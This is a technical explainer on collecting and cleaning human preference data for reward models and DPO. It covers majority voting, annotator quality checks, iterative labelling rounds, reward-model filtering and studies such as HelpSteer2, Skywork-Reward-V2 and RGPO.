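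Voting is a less efficient way to reduce label errors. If each annotator errs on 16% of pairs, a majority vote of three lowers the rate to 7%. That makes a pair 1.6 times as informative but takes three times as many labels. At any error rate, a majority vote of three makes a pair at most 2.25 times as informative. When mistakes are random and new pairs are easy to get, the model therefore learns more from three pairs labeled once each than from one pair labeled three times.

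This calculation treats every error as equally harmful. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the quality of the rejected one. A flipped label turns the worse response into the chosen one, so the damage depends on how bad that response is. If both responses are good, the policy still learns from a good one after a flip. This might be another reason why MT-Bench scores can stay flat when researchers flip the labels.

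We can use the same reasoning to choose which pairs to label twice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two responses' scores differ by $g$, an annotator picks the worse one with probability $\sigma(-g)$, which loses $g$ points. The expected loss is therefore $g\,\sigma(-g)$, which is 0.09 for a near-tie with a gap of 0.2, 0.28 for a gap of 1.3, and 0.07 for a gap of 4. It peaks near a gap of 1.3, where annotators pick the better response about 79% of the time, so a second label is worth most on those pairs. Annotators disagree more often about near-ties, but picking the worse response there loses little.

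Careless clicks, by contrast, are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. If 10% of labels are careless clicks, the expected loss on a pair with a gap of 4 rises to about 0.46. These errors are also the easiest for a trained model to find from the loss, so a developer can use software to select suspicious pairs and pay people to check only those.

Correct labels can't make up for poor responses. Wu and colleagues distinguish wrong orderings from low-quality text. They tested the effect of low-quality text by adding poor film reviews to the supervised training that comes before DPO. With the same preference pairs, the model trained on better reviews earned clearly more reward after DPO. The equivalent problem in preference data is a pair of bad responses, such as the 35% of Llama 2's safety pairs in which both were unsafe. A careful annotator can pick the less harmful response, but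 DPO will then make an unsafe response more likely relative to a worse one. For such a pair, paying someone to write or edit a better response probably helps more than paying for a second label.

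## How is preference data improved in repeated rounds?

Some projects collect preference data in rounds and use what they learn in one round to improve the next. A developer can't know before labelling starts which pairs will need a second judgement or which rule annotators will misread, but the first labels reveal much of this.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer wants labels for 10,000 pairs of answers to history questions. Every annotator first labels the same pilot batch of about 100 pairs. The developer measures agreement, discusses the disputed pairs with the annotators and rewrites the guideline where it left a question open. The annotators then label the pilot pairs again, along with some new ones, because people who remember the discussion will agree more on the old pairs even if the new guideline is no clearer. They then label the main batch, which has hidden checks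 mixed in. After training, the new model writes the responses for the next round.

| Step | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pilot batch | Criteria missing from the guideline, and pairs that nobody can judge |
| Agreement check | Rules that annotators interpret differently |
| Discussion of disputed pairs | Whether a dispute comes from a mistake, an unclear rule or different tastes |
| Revised guideline and relabelling | New wording that doesn't settle the disputes |
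| Hidden repeats in the main batch | Careless or unstable judgement |
| Known-answer items in the main batch | Mistakes that annotators make consistently or share |
| Training and testing | Labels from which a model learns little |
| Pairs from the new model | Flaws that the old model's responses didn't have |

A pilot can also supply the criteria. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, three annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in 100 responses and explained why in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, then gave four new annotators these reasons as checkboxes. The new annotators still rarely marked the same passages or reasons, so a shared list of criteria doesn't guarantee that people will apply it the same way.

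Small pilots detect only large problems. If two annotators agree on 73 of 100 pairs, their true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 81%, so a five-point rise after a guideline change may be luck.

Hidden repeats and known-answer items are most useful together, since repeats alone miss annotators who are consistently wrong. Those annotators may need a better explanation of the guideline, while annotators who do badly on both checks probably aren't reading closely. If an annotator passes the known-answer items but answers repeats inconsistently, the known-answer items may be too easy, or the responses in the repeated pairs may be too similar in quality to rank reliably.

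The developer can also pool these checks to assess the quality of the whole batch. If annotators get 80 of 500 known-answer items wrong, the error rate on such items is 16%, give or take about three percentage points. The developer can learn little from this rate about questions of taste, which have no known answer. The developer also needs to replace the items regularly, since an annotator who recognises the Everest question will take more care with it.

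### Why labels on an older model's answers lose value

Meta's work on Llama 2 in 2023 is the best-known early example of collecting preference data in rounds. According to *Llama 2*, Meta gathered comparisons in weekly batches, held out 1,000 examples from each batch as a test set, and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. As the model improved, its responses changed, and a reward model can quickly become less accurate on responses unlike those in its training data. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from the latest models before each new version.

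The Everest question shows the problem with reusing old preference pairs. Suppose the first model often answers 100 °C, and training on the labels changes its answer to 70 °C. The old pair is still correct, but further training on it has little effect. Once the policy favours the right answer by a margin of 4, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.02. The new model might add that food cooks faster at the summit because water boils sooner, when it actually cooks more slowly. If no earlier pair contained this mistake, the reward model has no direct evidence about how to score it, and reinforcement learning may make it more common.

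Old labels can still help a reward model generalise. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' responses in its training data and saw no harm from them.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most RLHF implementations still collect their preference data once, from fixed models. A recent exception is *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which documents 15 versions of a production chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. It reports sustained gains in user engagement, human win rates and reward model performance. But improvement across versions can't show how much the fresh preference data contributed. Engagement is also a risky target, because users may return to a model that flatters them.

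In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more directly. They updated the reward model and the language model as new choices arrived, and with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Their method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to select informative comparisons, so the tenfold reduction in labels can't be attributed to fresh responses alone. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a thousandfold reduction at one million labels.

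### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA revised its process while collecting the data. About 1,000 annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

Annotators' agreement on helpfulness began at a weighted kappa of 0.465. NVIDIA and its supplier, Scale AI, then clarified difficult cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear and whether coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. NVIDIA then raised it to 0.791 by dropping the roughly 10%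 of samples on which annotators still differed too much.

The clearer rules may have helped, but the figures don't show how much. The team kept only the three closest scores when five people had judged a response, and excluded about half of all annotations during the project. Such filtering raises agreement by itself, as with HelpSteer3-Preference.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA released direct comparisons that the annotators had made alongside these scores. For each pair, the annotators chose one of six preference strengths, from −3 to 3 with no zero, or marked both responses as invalid. Raw agreement was 0.489. Agreement rose to 0.843 when NVIDIA kept only the three closest judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where these still differed by more than two points. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118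 pairs.

The last filter removes a pair with judgements of −1, −1 and 1, even though two of the three annotators preferred the same response. A dataset can therefore reach a very high kappa partly because it no longer contains close calls.

### From below 60% to above 80%

Wang and colleagues also trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, as a reward model on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets. They tested each version on RewardBench. In its Chat-Hard category, a model must tell a good response from an excellent one, and guessing would score 50%.

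| Training data | Chat-Hard | Average of four main categories | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.6 | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| Open Assistant | 59.2 | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| HelpSteer | 59.7 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 66.5 |

Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 score more than 20 points higher on Chat-Hard than those trained on HH-RLHF, even though HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs and HH-RLHF has more than ten times as many. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites this result as evidence that poor data can limit a reward model whatever the training method. However, the two datasets also differ in ways other than label accuracy.

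HelpSteer is the closest match to HelpSteer2, because its annotators scored the same five qualities under similar guidelines. It had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three. But HelpSteer's responses also came from a weaker model and were a third as long on average, and its prompts were business tasks instead of everyday chatbot requests. HelpSteer2's pairs therefore look more like those in Chat-Hard, and Wang and colleagues attribute its success there partly to this similarity.

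They also credit the training method, which predicts five separate scores instead of a single preference. The method can't be the main reason for the gap, since HelpSteer has the same five scores and stayed below 60%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model also reached 80.3 on Chat-Hard. It started from a newer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 70.2 as a judge without this training, so the two 80.3 scores aren't directly comparable.

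The last column, Prior Sets, gives another reason for caution. It consists of test pairs from older preference datasets, and HelpSteer2 scores lowest on it, although the four versions are within 2.3 points of each other. Chat-Hard scores are also weak evidence of how good a policy the data will produce. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small reward model trained on UltraFeedback did little better than chance on Chat-Hard, yet Ivison and colleagues got their best policies from UltraFeedback with both DPO and PPO.

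A cleaner test would train two reward models on HelpSteer2's own responses, one using a single raw judgement per response and the other using the combined judgements, with no pairs removed. Any difference between the models would then come from the labels.

### Joint curation by people and models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer to such a test, because it compares ways of checking public preference pairs that already exist. The project collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Its first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about one million pairs:

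1. People check a set of pairs under a strict protocol. These "gold" labels serve as the test set.
2. A reward model trains on "silver" labels from language models, and the researchers find the gold pairs it gets wrong.
3. Software retrieves up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each mistake, and fewer for pairs that the reward model got right with confidence.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs after seeing similar pairs that people have labelled, and the next round begins.

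Each round therefore concentrates the new labels where the reward model is weak. In an experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs increased the gain from their labels by 0.9 points.

The labelling procedure also affected the gain. When people saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points. Giving them notes on the task and on what a good response should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, which required a web search for factual claims and allowed help from language models, raised it to 3.2. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the first two gains are hard to tell apart, but the third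 is much larger than either.

In the second stage, language models and reward models filtered the remaining pairs without human help. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting data, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best. These results are strong evidence that curation matters for reward models, but weaker evidence about label errors, because curation also changes which prompts and responses remain.

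### Filtering public datasets with a reward model

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this idea that takes less work to DPO. They scored the responses in five public datasets with an existing reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

The other 20% to 30% aren't all labelling errors. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the reward model independently errs on 15% of pairs. The model and the labels will then disagree on 22% of pairs. Discarding those pairs would lower the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 2%, but 61% of the discarded labels would be correct ones on pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

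The first filter that Djuhera and colleagues tried had this drawback. It required a well-written prompt, agreement with the reward model and a fairly high score for the chosen response. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher on average with the filtered data than with TuluDPO (54.16 versus 53.96), but it was worse at following instructions and writing code. Requests for information made up a much smaller share of the filtered data, and the share of reasoning tasks fell from 19% to 6%.

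The researchers then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, and 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The Llama model averaged 56.04 when trained on the resulting 190,000 pairs, called UltraMix. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 62.05 with UltraMix and 59.56 with TuluDPO. UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on the six other models tested. Since UltraMix combines five datasets and changes the balance of tasks, removing wrong labels doesn't explain all of its advantage.

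Filtering can make the labels worse if the filter shares the annotators' bias. Take 300 pairs in which the correct response is short and the wrong one is long. Annotators choose the long response in 100 of them. Suppose a reward model with a similar bias prefers the long response in 80 of those 100 pairs, and in 70 of the 200 that the annotators got right. If the filter keeps only the pairs where the model agrees with the annotators, it keeps 80 wrong labels and 130 correct ones, so the share of correct labels falls from 67% to 62%.

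The second stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2* carries this risk because one of its filters keeps every pair on which the current reward model agrees with the label, without further checks. Another filter uses a reward model trained only on human-checked labels, which helps if those labels are less biased. The finished 8B model was tested on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong responses. It scored 86.5 in the hardest condition, while the best earlier reward model in the comparison scored 62.8. The 8B model therefore doesn't seem to have learned a strong bias towards the styles in that test, though it could have other biases.

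Developers can check for this problem by having people label a random sample of the kept pairs and a random sample of the discarded pairs. They can also compare the two groups by task and by the difference in length between the responses in each pair.

### Relabel, drop or down-weight?

Once a developer has found doubtful pairs, how to treat each one depends on the probability $q$ that its label is correct. The evidence in the label is roughly proportional to $2q-1$, so a label with a 90% chance of being correct should get a weight of 0.8, and one with a 60% chance should get 0.2. At 50% the weight is zero, and the developer should drop the pair. Below 50% the weight is negative, which means swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

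Swapping needs an accurate checker. If labels are wrong at rate $e$ and the checker errs independently at rate $c$, most of the labels it disputes are wrong only when

$$e(1-c)>c(1-e),\qquad\text{that is, when } e>c.$$

The reward model in the earlier example fails this test because it is wrong on 15% of pairs, while the labels are wrong on 10%. Swapping every disputed pair would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 15%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used stronger checks, and adding swapped pairs from its discarded pool raised the 8B model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. The labels in that pool were probably wrong more often than right.

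Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, combines all three treatments. Its estimate of the true preference can reverse a pair's label, and it drops pairs that it considers ties. It then weights the DPO loss on the remaining pairs by

$$\tilde s=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(1-H)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. If five annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51.

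The researchers tested the parts separately by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on MultiPref. The table gives win rates against older GPT-4 models.

| Treatment of the votes | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on pooled votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Drop pairs with the least confident annotators | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Down-weight disputed pairs only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
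| Re-estimate labels and drop ties only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| RGPO, all three | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Down-weighting didn't help on its own, but added about a point once the labels had been re-estimated. Most of the gain came from re-estimating labels and dropping ties. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of those two steps, and RGPO treated 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when votes counted equally. Dropping low-confidence pairs did almost as well on Arena-Hard.

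The gains are also uneven. With a Qwen model, RGPO lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. On HelpSteer2's individual votes, ordinary DPO lowered the Llama model's score from 36.9% before training to 35.0%, and RGPO reached only 36.7%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the list as a substitute, which makes the reliability estimates for that dataset doubtful.

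### How to spend 10,000 judgements

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 judgements, and each has a 16% chance of being wrong. The last column of the table converts each plan into an equivalent number of error-free labels, using the sample-size formula from the discussion of label flips.

| Plan | Pairs | Wrong final labels | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement per pair | 10,000 | 16% | 4,600 |
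| Two per pair, and a third if they differ | 4,400 | 7% | 3,300 |
| Three per pair | 3,333 | 7% | 2,500 |

Collecting a third vote only when the first two disagree gives the same majority labels as always collecting three, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Even with this saving, voting is less useful for training than collecting one judgement per pair.

Collecting three judgements per pair becomes the better choice once preparing a pair takes longer than making about 2.3 judgements, as it may when an expert has to write each prompt or find a document for it. At the 419 seconds per comparison that CH-Wang and colleagues measured, the break-even point is 16 minutes of preparation. For the plan with an optional third vote, it is between seven and eight minutes.

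Several judgements per pair are also better for a test set, where wrong labels hide real differences between models. A single judgement per pair doesn't show how much annotators disagree, and a method like RGPO can't use it to estimate reliability.

Experiments also favour spreading a fixed number of labels over many prompts. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, varied how many responses to each prompt were labelled. With two random responses to every prompt, DPO beat the starting model 57% to 58% of the time. The win rate was 58% with four responses to half of the prompts, but fell to 53% with 128 responses to one prompt in 64. It was highest, at 60%, when they generated many responses to every prompt and labelled only two that were typical and different from each other. A reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment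 measures the value of variety but not the effect of human error.

A mixed plan can combine these advantages. The developer could spend 1,500 judgements on 500 randomly chosen pairs, with three annotators per pair, and the other 8,500 on separate pairs, with one annotator per pair. The 500 pairs would provide a test set and an estimate of disagreement, and the developer would still have 8,500 pairs for training. If annotators disagreed mainly about one type of question in the 500 pairs, the next round could begin with a pilot on that type.
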